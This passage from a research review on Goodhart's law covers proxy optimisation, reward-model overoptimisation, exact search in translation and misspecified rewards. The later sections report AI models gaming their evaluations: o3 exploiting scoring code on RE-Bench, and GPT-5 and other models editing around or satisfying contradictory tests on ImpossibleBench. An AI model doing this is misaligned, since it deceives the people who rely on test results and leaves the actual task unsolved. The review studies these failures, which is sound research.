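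Majka and El-Mhamdi study another dependent case, in which large errors are likely only for options with a true value close to zero, the lowest possible. The average true value of the selected options falls to zero, and at a given score it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Lighter tails look worse here, contrary to the rule that heavy tails are worse, because they make a given score rarer, so selecting at that score is stricter. When selections are equally strict, the tail makes almost no difference. The top 1% of options are worth about 0.01 on average, compared with 1 for the whole set, however heavy the tail is.

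### Why a KL penalty may not prevent reward hacking

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that even a strong KL penalty can fail to protect against rare errors. If the starting model's proxy scores have a heavy tail, then for any target score, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy beats the target while staying within that divergence of the starting model.

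To build such a policy, take all the outputs with scores above some high threshold t and raise their total probability to c/t, where c is a constant. These outputs score more than t, so together they raise the average score by at least about c. The cost in KL is roughly

(c/t) × log[(c/t)/(the original probability of scoring above t)].

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t rises.

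For example, suppose that the starting model's outputs score above x with probability 1/x³, so one in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that raises this share to one in 100 increases the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.15 nats. A policy that instead makes scores above a million appear once in 100,000 outputs gets the same increase with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the starting model's scores were standard normal, any policy that raised the average by 15 would have a divergence of at least 112.5 nats.

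The second policy behaves like the starting model in all but one output in 100,000, so if the true values have a light tail, their average can hardly change. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, where "catastrophic" means only that the model gains no true value despite an enormous proxy score.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that an ordinary penalty would let both the proxy score and the KL divergence grow, so the true value could also rise. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed level. A model could then raise its score by making its rare hacks more extreme, and stay at that level by making its ordinary answers worse. A bounded proxy would rule out the construction, but bounding can distort the objective. For instance, if a trading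 system's rewards are bounded, all losses beyond the bound receive the same reward.

They also proved that if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then the average true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Unlike the theorem about heavy tails, this result requires independence.

A counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows that the hopeful result is fragile. Suppose the true value is standard normal and the error is independent and normal with a variance of 4. An option that scores p is then worth p/5 on average, which grows without limit as p rises. If we now remove the error from every option with a true value outside the range −1 to 1, the proxy becomes more accurate, but high scores come almost entirely from ordinary options with large errors, because a true value of 10 is far rarer than an error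 of 9. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true value as 0. The limit is actually 1, because options with true values near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but either way stronger selection no longer brings unlimited gains.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with about 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random word fragments, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 2 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random text were harder to interpret, but its scores on Llama's texts, which are closer to real use, showed no sign of a heavy tail.

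Random samples reveal little about extreme scores, so the study also included a direct search for sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's outputs, but Llama would generate it with a probability of only about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would use about 13 nats of KL to raise its average score by about 0.02. That is a very small gain for that much KL, since best-of-n uses the same amount to choose among more than a million draws.

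This is fairly good evidence that the hacks described in the theorem were not available in these two models. It is weaker evidence about the errors, because Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the proxy score rather than the tail of its difference from the true value. Their search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

If errors have light tails and are independent of the true value, the theory predicts that the gold score won't fall, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors weren't independent of the true value, because the features that produce high errors may also make an answer worse. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

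Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the tail results. Nobody can write down the true objective for a general-purpose AI, so the tail of the error can't be measured, and nobody can predict when further optimisation will start to do harm. They argue that the strong form of Goodhart's law is therefore a plausible default, because the error can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the strong form is likely. That depends on whether options with extreme errors are common enough for the search to find, and whether they tend to be bad. Their point about unconstrained directions is relevant here, but it relies on the argument that omitted features compete with measured ones, not on the statistics of tails.

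### Four Goodhart effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the true objective: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional effect is the optimiser's curse, and it occurs with any inexact proxy. Stronger search widens the gap between the selected option's score and its true value, but if the errors are independent, that option is on average no worse than one chosen at random.

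The extremal effect occurs when the highest scores lie in a region where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. The designer may have fitted a simple formula to ordinary cases, or the world may work differently at the extremes. For instance, an instrument may read too low in winds above the speed it was built for. Gans's output C, the diverging row of nine and the happiness example are also cases of this effect. Stronger search makes it worse by reaching options that a weaker search would miss, and the loss can exceed all the gains from selection.

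El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose past suggestions shift a user's tastes. Their proxy underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 random settings of the system, the proxy and the true objective had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true score was 56,539, but the setting with the highest proxy score had a true score of only 986.

The causal effect arises when an optimiser acts on the world instead of choosing among existing options. A school that admits pupils with high test scores is selecting, and the scores may still reflect ability. If a teacher then coaches pupils in test-taking, scores rise without a matching rise in knowledge, and changing the recorded marks completely breaks the link between scores and knowledge. A longer search through harmless actions wouldn't cause these failures. The danger grows when a stronger optimiser can also find or carry out actions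 that change the measurement, especially if these are easier than improving what it is meant to measure.

The adversarial effect involves other people or systems with goals of their own. In a well-known story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Relying more heavily on a score gives others more reason to manipulate it. Stricter selection can also increase the proportion of manipulated entries among those selected. Suppose five of 1,000 job applicants cheated on a test and got the five highest scores. Cheats make up 1% of the interviewees if an employer interviews the top half of applicants, but all of them if it interviews only the top five.

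## Experiments that strengthen the search and keep the objective fixed

An experimenter can separate the effect of a stronger search from the quality of its objective by keeping the proxy fixed, searching harder for outputs that score well on it, and measuring the true objective separately. Machine translation is an unusually clean case because researchers have run a search that provably finds the proxy's global optimum. Nobody can do this for a reward model that scores free text, so experiments with reward models increase sampling or training instead and track a stand-in for the true objective.

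### How a translation system searches

A neural translation system builds a translation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a marker that ends the sentence. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the system searches for the translation with the highest probability. This probability is a proxy for the true objective, a good translation.

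The system can't check every possible translation, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more translations of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps the n most probable partial translations, extends each with every possible token, and again keeps the n most probable. It stops when the most probable one is complete.

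Suppose a system is translating "It's raining" into German, and the table gives the probability of each token in three possible outputs. At every step, all tokens not shown have a probability of at most 0.1.

| | "Es regnet" | "Regen fällt" | Empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.5 | 0.4 | none |
| Second word | 0.4 | 0.45 | none |
| End marker | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Whole translation | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

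Greedy search starts with "Es" and ends with "Es regnet", which has a score of 0.08. A beam of two keeps both "Es" and "Regen" as first words, drops the empty translation, and ends with "Regen fällt", which has a score of 0.09. The global optimum is the empty translation, with a score of 0.1.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the global optimum by adding a depth-first search, which follows one partial translation as far as it can before going back to try another. The search starts with the beam search result as the best translation so far. Each added token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. Once its probability falls below that of the best complete translation, the search can skip every translation that begins the same way, because none of them can be more probable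 than the best one.

In the example, the search starts with a probability of 0.09 to beat and soon finds the empty translation, at 0.1. "Es regnet" without its end marker has a probability of 0.2, so the search has to continue from there, but every continuation falls below 0.1. The same happens after "Regen fällt". All the other branches fall below 0.1 even sooner, so the empty translation is the most probable. The search visits only a tiny part of the space, but the result is guaranteed because it skips only translations that can't exceed 0.1.

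### What exact search found

Stahlberg and Byrne ran the three searches on 2,169 English sentences, using the same trained network each time. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output matches the words and phrases of a human translation.

| Search | Sentences where it missed the global optimum | BLEU | Length compared with the human translation | Empty translations |
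|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 29.3 | 102% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 30.3 | 100% | 0% |
| Exact | 0% | 2.1 | 6% | 51.8% |

A moderate increase in search raised BLEU by a point. Finding the global optimum every time reduced the score to almost zero, because the network's most probable output was empty for more than half the sentences. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still missed the global optimum for 53.6% of sentences. Its translations were already getting too short, and its BLEU score was lower than with a beam of 10.

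This result is a very direct counterexample to the hopeful argument. The exact search escapes every local optimum and finds the global one, so the first two premises hold by construction, but the third fails badly. BLEU is only a rough proxy for translation quality, but an empty output is clearly a bad translation.

The problem also appeared in other networks. The empty translation was the global optimum for 47.7% and 41.2% of sentences in two other designs. The figure was 25.8% for a larger and more carefully tuned network, which also scored highest with ordinary beam search, at 31.7. Better training had thus made empty global optima less common, but still too common for exact search to be safe. The problem was worst for long sentences, and the global optimum was empty for nearly all those above 40 tokens.

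### Repairing the length bias

This is largely because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a good translation has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008. An empty translation needs only one token, the end marker, so it ranks first even if the network gives that marker a probability of 0.001 at the start and the other 99.9% to translations that aren't empty.

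Stahlberg and Byrne first required each translation to be more than a quarter as long as its source, to rule out very short outputs. Many of the results were then between 0.3 and 0.5 times the source length. The bias had moved to the next shortest options, as often happens when a designer rules out a proxy's worst outputs.

Stahlberg and Byrne next fixed the exact length of the translation, or changed the score by dividing the log probability by the length, which is called length normalisation. These searches take much longer, so they dropped any sentence that took more than a day. The results below cover the remaining 48.3% of the test set, where every method scores higher than on the full set.

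| Search | Score | BLEU | Length compared with the human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of 10 | Probability | 37.0 | 100% |
| Exact | Probability | 27.2 | 74% |
| Exact, at the length the beam chose | Probability | 37.0 | 100% |
| Exact, at the length of the human translation | Probability | 37.9 | 101% |
| Beam of 10 | Length-normalised | 36.3 | 103% |
| Exact | Length-normalised | 36.4 | 103% |

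Exact search did no harm when the length was held fixed. The network's probabilities therefore rank translations of equal length well enough for exact search, and the damage comes from comparing translations of different lengths. Length normalisation also removed the damage, but exact search of the normalised score gained only 0.1 over a beam of 10, and both did worse than the beam had done with the original, biased score. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalisation doesn't fix a deeper fault in the model, and that ordinary systems depend on their search making the right number of errors.

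### Training a model whose best output is usable

Stahlberg and Kumar (2022), in *Jam or Cream First?*, looked for that fault in how networks handle ambiguity. In an ordinary network, the probabilities of all possible translations add up to 1, so equally good translations have to split the probability between them. If a sentence has a thousand good translations, each may have a low probability, even if the network identifies all of them as correct. The empty translation doesn't have to split its probability this way because it has no near-equivalents.

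Their network instead estimates, separately for each token, the probability that a correct translation could continue with that token. Several tokens can then have a probability close to 1 at the same step. Training raises the probability of the token in the human translation and lowers the probabilities of the others, and a weight sets how much the lowering counts.

With a low weight of 0.2, exact search on German-to-English translation scored 39.1 BLEU, nearly as high as the 39.3 from a beam of 4. With an ordinary network, switching from the beam to exact search lowered the score from 39.6 to 23.7. Across six translation directions, exact search lowered BLEU by 4.9 to 23.8 points for the ordinary networks and by 0.2 to 2.3 points for the new ones, so the better objective removed most of the harm from exact search.

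A designer who picks an objective by testing it with a weak search may pick one that fails under a stronger search. On German to English, greedy search worked best with the weight at 0.5, and a beam of 4 scored 40.3 with this weight, a point more than with 0.2. But the translations found by exact search got worse as the weight rose, and at about 1 they were as poor as an ordinary network's.

Neither study covers general-purpose chat models, but the length arithmetic applies to them too. An answer of 500 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total probability of about 10⁻²³. An empty answer is a single end token, so it is more probable than the full answer if that token's probability is above about 10⁻²³. What these models' most probable answers are like therefore depends on how small a probability training has left for stopping at once. This matters little for everyday use, because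 developers usually sample from these models rather than search for the single most probable text.

### Curves for a reward model

Optimising a chat model against a reward model is a more common way to apply strong optimisation. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare pairs of answers, and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a language model against each proxy by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

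They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With the starting model's average set to zero, two short formulas fitted the curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b are positive constants fitted to the data, with different values for each method. The constant a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it.

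Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b, where the gold score is a²/4b. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/2b as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at log d = a/b − 1.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
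| Gold score at the peak | a²/4b | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is gone | a/b | e^(a/b) |
| KL divergence there, compared with the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

If a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats of KL, which takes about 147 draws. Twenty-five draws give 94% of the peak gain. The gain disappears at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws. Because best-of-n moves along the curve slowly, a designer would need far more draws than the peak requires to end up worse off than at the start, although a smaller a or a larger b would reduce the number needed.

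Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, then found that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. They acknowledge that their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score itself.

### What a larger reward model, more data or a larger policy changes

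Larger reward models gave higher gold scores, and the constants changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of the constant a worked for reward models of all sizes, while b fell as they grew. In the formula, lowering b moves the peak further out and, as long as b is below a, makes it higher. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. A better proxy therefore allows stronger optimisation before the gold score starts to fall.

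More data also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, while training once on 8,000 different ones did. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data.

Surprisingly, the larger language model in this experiment did not exploit the proxy's errors more than the smaller one. The model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy score and gold score was almost the same too. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues thought neither model capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model.

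They suggest that most of the fall comes from the extremal effect, as optimised answers move away from those the reward model saw in training. Fresh comparisons on the new answers should then help. If a designer splits a total distance d into k rounds, training a new reward model before each, and if a and b stay the same and distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)). The total is

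d(a − b·log d + b·log k),

which is higher than the single-round score by b·d·log k. Gao and colleagues derived this without testing it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

### What the gold model leaves out

The experimenters define the true objective as the gold model's score, so they can measure it without error. The results show how a proxy learned from a limited number of labels departs from the gold model that produced those labels, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want.

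An example from Gao and colleagues shows the difference. They asked a model the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used best-of-n with a small proxy to select answers. The table summarises some of the selected answers.

| Draws | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
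| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer to the riddle is a sponge, and best-of-10 finds it. Best-of-30,000 gives an answer about potholes that any human judge would reject as a solution, yet it gets a higher gold score. One question is weak evidence about averages over many.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge this second source of error. People who label answers may also pick the one that only appears to do what they want, as happened when human judges rewarded a simulated robot hand that only seemed to be grasping a ball. The proxy and the gold model may share some errors too, since both are language models trained in similar ways. Optimisation could then exploit these errors while both scores rise. For both reasons, human satisfaction may start to fall sooner than the gold model's score does in such an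 experiment.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods don't use a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. DPO still optimises a proxy, because the change in an answer's log-probability acts as an implied reward.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven settings of the KL divergence constraint. Their stand-in for the true objective was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

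For all three methods, the win rate tended to rise and then fall as the KL divergence grew. With the looser constraints, models did best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the training data, and got worse from there. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these curves too. A quadratic in d (the best-of-n formula plus a constant) fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula for it.

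Model size mattered more here than it did for Gao and colleagues. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to decline almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, declined little or not at all. The two results are compatible because in these methods the same network is both the optimiser and the proxy. A larger network is therefore both a stronger optimiser and a better proxy, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

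Rafailov and colleagues trace the failures to gaps in the data. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one judgement preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. If A and B started out equally likely, the training loss is lowest whenever they stay equally likely, whatever happens to C. A model that gives A and B half the time each therefore has the same loss as one that almost always gives C, although nobody judged C. As with the image classifiers that fitted their training images perfectly, the proxy has many global optima, and searching harder doesn't determine which one training reaches.

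Like a gold model's scores, GPT-4's verdicts come from a model instead of the people who would read the summaries, and any preference GPT-4 has for long or fluent answers would distort them.

### How gains grow with preference data

Gao and colleagues left open how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer that the permitted KL divergence, K, and the number of comparisons, M, each limit this gain.

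Their theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. A policy that moves K nats from its starting point can raise the average reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations. The data set the other ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the designer has no reason to expect any other answer to be better than average. The best of N normal draws is on average no more than √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. If p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then

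gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller budget determines the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues also show that a designer can get close to it by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals their full order, and picking the best relevant one. For large budgets, the resulting gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling.

In this theory, stronger optimisation eventually stops helping but doesn't have to hurt. The proxy scores each answer by its expected reward given the comparisons, so a policy with a higher average score also has a higher expected reward. The fall in reward that Gao and colleagues measured must come from some way that real reward models differ from this proxy, such as giving confident scores to answers unlike any in their data.

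To test the data ceiling, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired the answers, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each of ten amounts of data, starting at 600 comparisons, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached for any n.

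For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. It still explained at least 94.7% with larger proxies, with a smoother form of selection, and when about a third of the labels were flipped at random to imitate inconsistent judges. The evidence against a line in log M is weaker, since that line explained 99.0% in the first test and fit slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. √(log M) fit clearly better than log M only for the larger proxies with clean labels.

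If the gain is proportional to √(log M), doubling it requires multiplying log M by four, which means raising M to the fourth power. A designer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. If the gain is proportional to log M, doubling it requires only squaring M, so the same designer would need only a million. Across the whole experiment, a 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only 40%. These figures follow from the theory, but the fitted lines also include a constant, so measured gains may not grow by exactly these factors.

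The theory also suggests that the KL budget should grow in step with log M, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one brings no further gain. The measured peaks slightly overstate what a designer could expect in practice, because Aouad and colleagues found the best n by consulting the gold model. A designer with only human judges would have to estimate it from a limited number of judgements. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences, and with training instead of selection, to later work.

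### The possible shapes of the curve

In these experiments, the true value often rises and then falls, but it can follow other patterns. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four for best-of-n and similar methods. The table uses an invented example in which a model's outputs are divided by proxy score into a bottom half, a next 49% and a top 1%. Only the true values differ between rows.

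| Shape | True values, from the bottom group to the top | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Rise, then fall | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Fall, then rise | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Decline from the start | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

In the third row, the proxy scores middling outputs inaccurately but the very best ones accurately, so a designer who stopped at ten draws would wrongly conclude that selection does harm.

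A flawed proxy can still produce steady improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which the proxy scores every output too high by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the expected true value changes direction at most once as n grows, for any bounded true objective. This is too broad. Suppose the bottom half of outputs are worth 0, the next 49% are worth 1, the next 0.99% are worth 0, and the top 0.01% are worth 1. The expected value under best-of-n is then

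0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

The average true value of the selected draw rises from 0.49 for one draw to 0.90 for ten, falls to 0.10 for 1,000, and climbs to almost 1 for 100,000. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n when the true value itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, as in the four rows of the table. Without that assumption, a designer can't rule out a recovery after seeing the true value peak and fall, or a fall after seeing it rise steadily.

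Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxies on the preferences of a gold model, AlpacaRM, using 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, sometimes with a quarter of the labels flipped. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell as the number of draws increased, so a moderate number was best. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, a single draw was best.

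## Whether more capable agents exploit proxies more

Best-of-n sampling gets stronger only by drawing more outputs. A more capable agent may differ from a weaker one in several ways at once, such as having a larger network, longer training, better sensors, finer control over its actions or a better understanding of its task. Some of these differences help it exploit a proxy, and others help it do the task properly. As Wahi points out, an optimiser that moves far from its starting behaviour may end up where the proxy is accurate, while a small change may be enough to exploit a nearby error.

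### Nine misspecified rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, were the first to test systematically how capability affects reward hacking. They used four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars on a road network, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine misspecified proxies for these tasks, trained reinforcement learning agents on each proxy, and scored the agents on a true objective, which they had also written. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

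| Task | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health costs too little weight | No | – |
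| Epidemic | Leaves out political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost to the patient | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a network size where the agents also started to behave differently.

### The car that stays on the ramp

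In one traffic case, the agent controls cars joining a highway from a ramp. As in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true objective is a short commute. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the highway traffic did not have to slow down.

In the following example, with invented numbers, ten cars drive along a 1,000-metre stretch of highway and an eleventh is waiting to join.

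| | The car merges | The car stays on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ten highway cars | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the eleventh car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed (the proxy) | 20 m/s | 22.7 m/s |
| Average journey time, if a stopped car takes ten minutes | 50 seconds | 91 seconds |

Stopping the eleventh car raises the proxy if the other ten speed up by more than 10%. With 50 cars on the highway, a gain of just over 2% would be enough. The proxy fails because the cars on the highway far outnumber those on the ramp, so one stopped car hardly affects the average.

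As in the diverging row of nine, the weaker optimiser's result was good and the stronger one's was bad. But the experiment doesn't show that merging was a local optimum, because the small networks may have been unable to represent the stopping policy.

A small gain in skill can change behaviour abruptly. Suppose merging earns a proxy score of 20 at any level of skill, while stopping earns 19 for one agent and 21 for a slightly better one. The better agent stops instead of merging, and the average journey time jumps although the proxy score rises only from 20 to 21. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, however, the proxy reward also rose sharply at the threshold. This suggests that agents just below the threshold had failed to find, or couldn't carry out, a plan that would have scored much better. Pan and colleagues warn that nobody could have predicted these changes by extrapolating from smaller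 networks.

Whether some of the other cases are harmful depends more on what one counts as the true objective. In the epidemic, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because people may resent strict rules when few people are visibly ill. In the insulin task, larger networks did more to reduce the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. By this measure the larger networks' treatment was more expensive, but a patient willing to pay for a lower risk might not call that harm.

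### Proxies that did no harm

In Riverraid, a plane flies over a river and scores points by destroying enemies and passing checkpoints. One proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, which seems likely to reduce the points from destroying enemies. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the proxy and the true reward rose together. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it was safe but earned no points for moving forward.

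Four of the nine proxies included the right considerations but gave one of them too little weight, and only one of those four did harm. The other five left something out, replaced it or measured it in only one place, and all of them did harm except the shooting penalty in Riverraid. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the happiness example, where a partial weight on beauty was enough to prevent a loss.

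Pan and colleagues also found no reward hacking with proxies that correlated very strongly with the true reward, and the most when the proxy was average speed on the highway, which correlated negatively with it. Some proxies did harm despite a clearly positive correlation. The correlation was usually lower for fully trained agents than for agents early in training, but still high, so a designer who checked it would have had little warning.

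The harmless cases are also less certain than the table suggests, because it covers only the effect of network size. When Pan and colleagues varied the length of training instead, the Riverraid proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement did cause harm. Both rewards rose at first, but further training raised the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

They also tried giving agents finer control and better information. In traffic, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. In the epidemic, more testing for infections lowered the true reward slightly, again with no clear effect on the proxy. These agents were more capable, but they weren't stronger optimisers in the sense used here, because they didn't raise the proxy further. Perhaps they had more ways to reach the same proxy score, and nothing in the proxy favoured those with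 higher true reward.

### The same model on two sets of tasks

Pan and colleagues' agents learned only from their simulators, whereas language models start with broad knowledge and can often identify an exploit as something the designers didn't want. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tried to get high scores by exploiting its tests instead of solving its tasks.

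METR found this behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gives o3's rate on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as 30.4%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in every run.

The model was the same in both, so its capability can't explain the difference. METR suggests that RE-Bench may have prompted the behaviour by showing the model the entire scoring function. RE-Bench's tasks may also have been harder, and they used different supporting software. METR had the impression that o3 exploited its tests substantially more than earlier models did, but it hadn't measured the overall rates of exploitation for different models.

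High ability doesn't always lead to exploitation. METR paid people to attempt the same tasks as the models, with more money for higher scores, and knew of only one person who had exploited a task the way the models did. But the people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few of them used these.

### Tasks that a model can pass only by cheating

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, compared models on programming tasks with no honest way to pass. They took short, self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench and faults to repair in real software projects from SWE-bench, then changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version they changed the expected result of one test, and in the "conflicting" version they added a test that contradicted another. They told the models to follow the instructions rather than the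 tests, so any pass meant a model had broken that instruction.

Zhong and colleagues report that more capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks. Anthropic's models were an exception, as the newer and more capable Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench. On the conflicting tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%.

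This measure combines a model's willingness to cheat with its ability to do so. A weak model that tries to satisfy contradictory tests and fails counts as honest. The rate can therefore rise with capability even if stronger models are no more inclined to cheat. But successful cheating is what matters to anyone who relies on the test results.

The wording of the instructions often made more difference than the choice of model. On conflicting tasks from LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt, but 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and report any faulty test. Like GPT-5, o3 cheated more than 85% of the time under loose prompts, but it still cheated 33% of the time under the strict one. Here the more capable model followed the clear instruction better. On a RE-Bench task, METR found that telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect.

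### The effect of training models to reason

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself removes many of the differences between developers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason. It uses eight settings in which exploiting the task takes little skill. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model has to complete several small tasks, but the description of one is missing and the automatic check accepts any invented answer in the right format.

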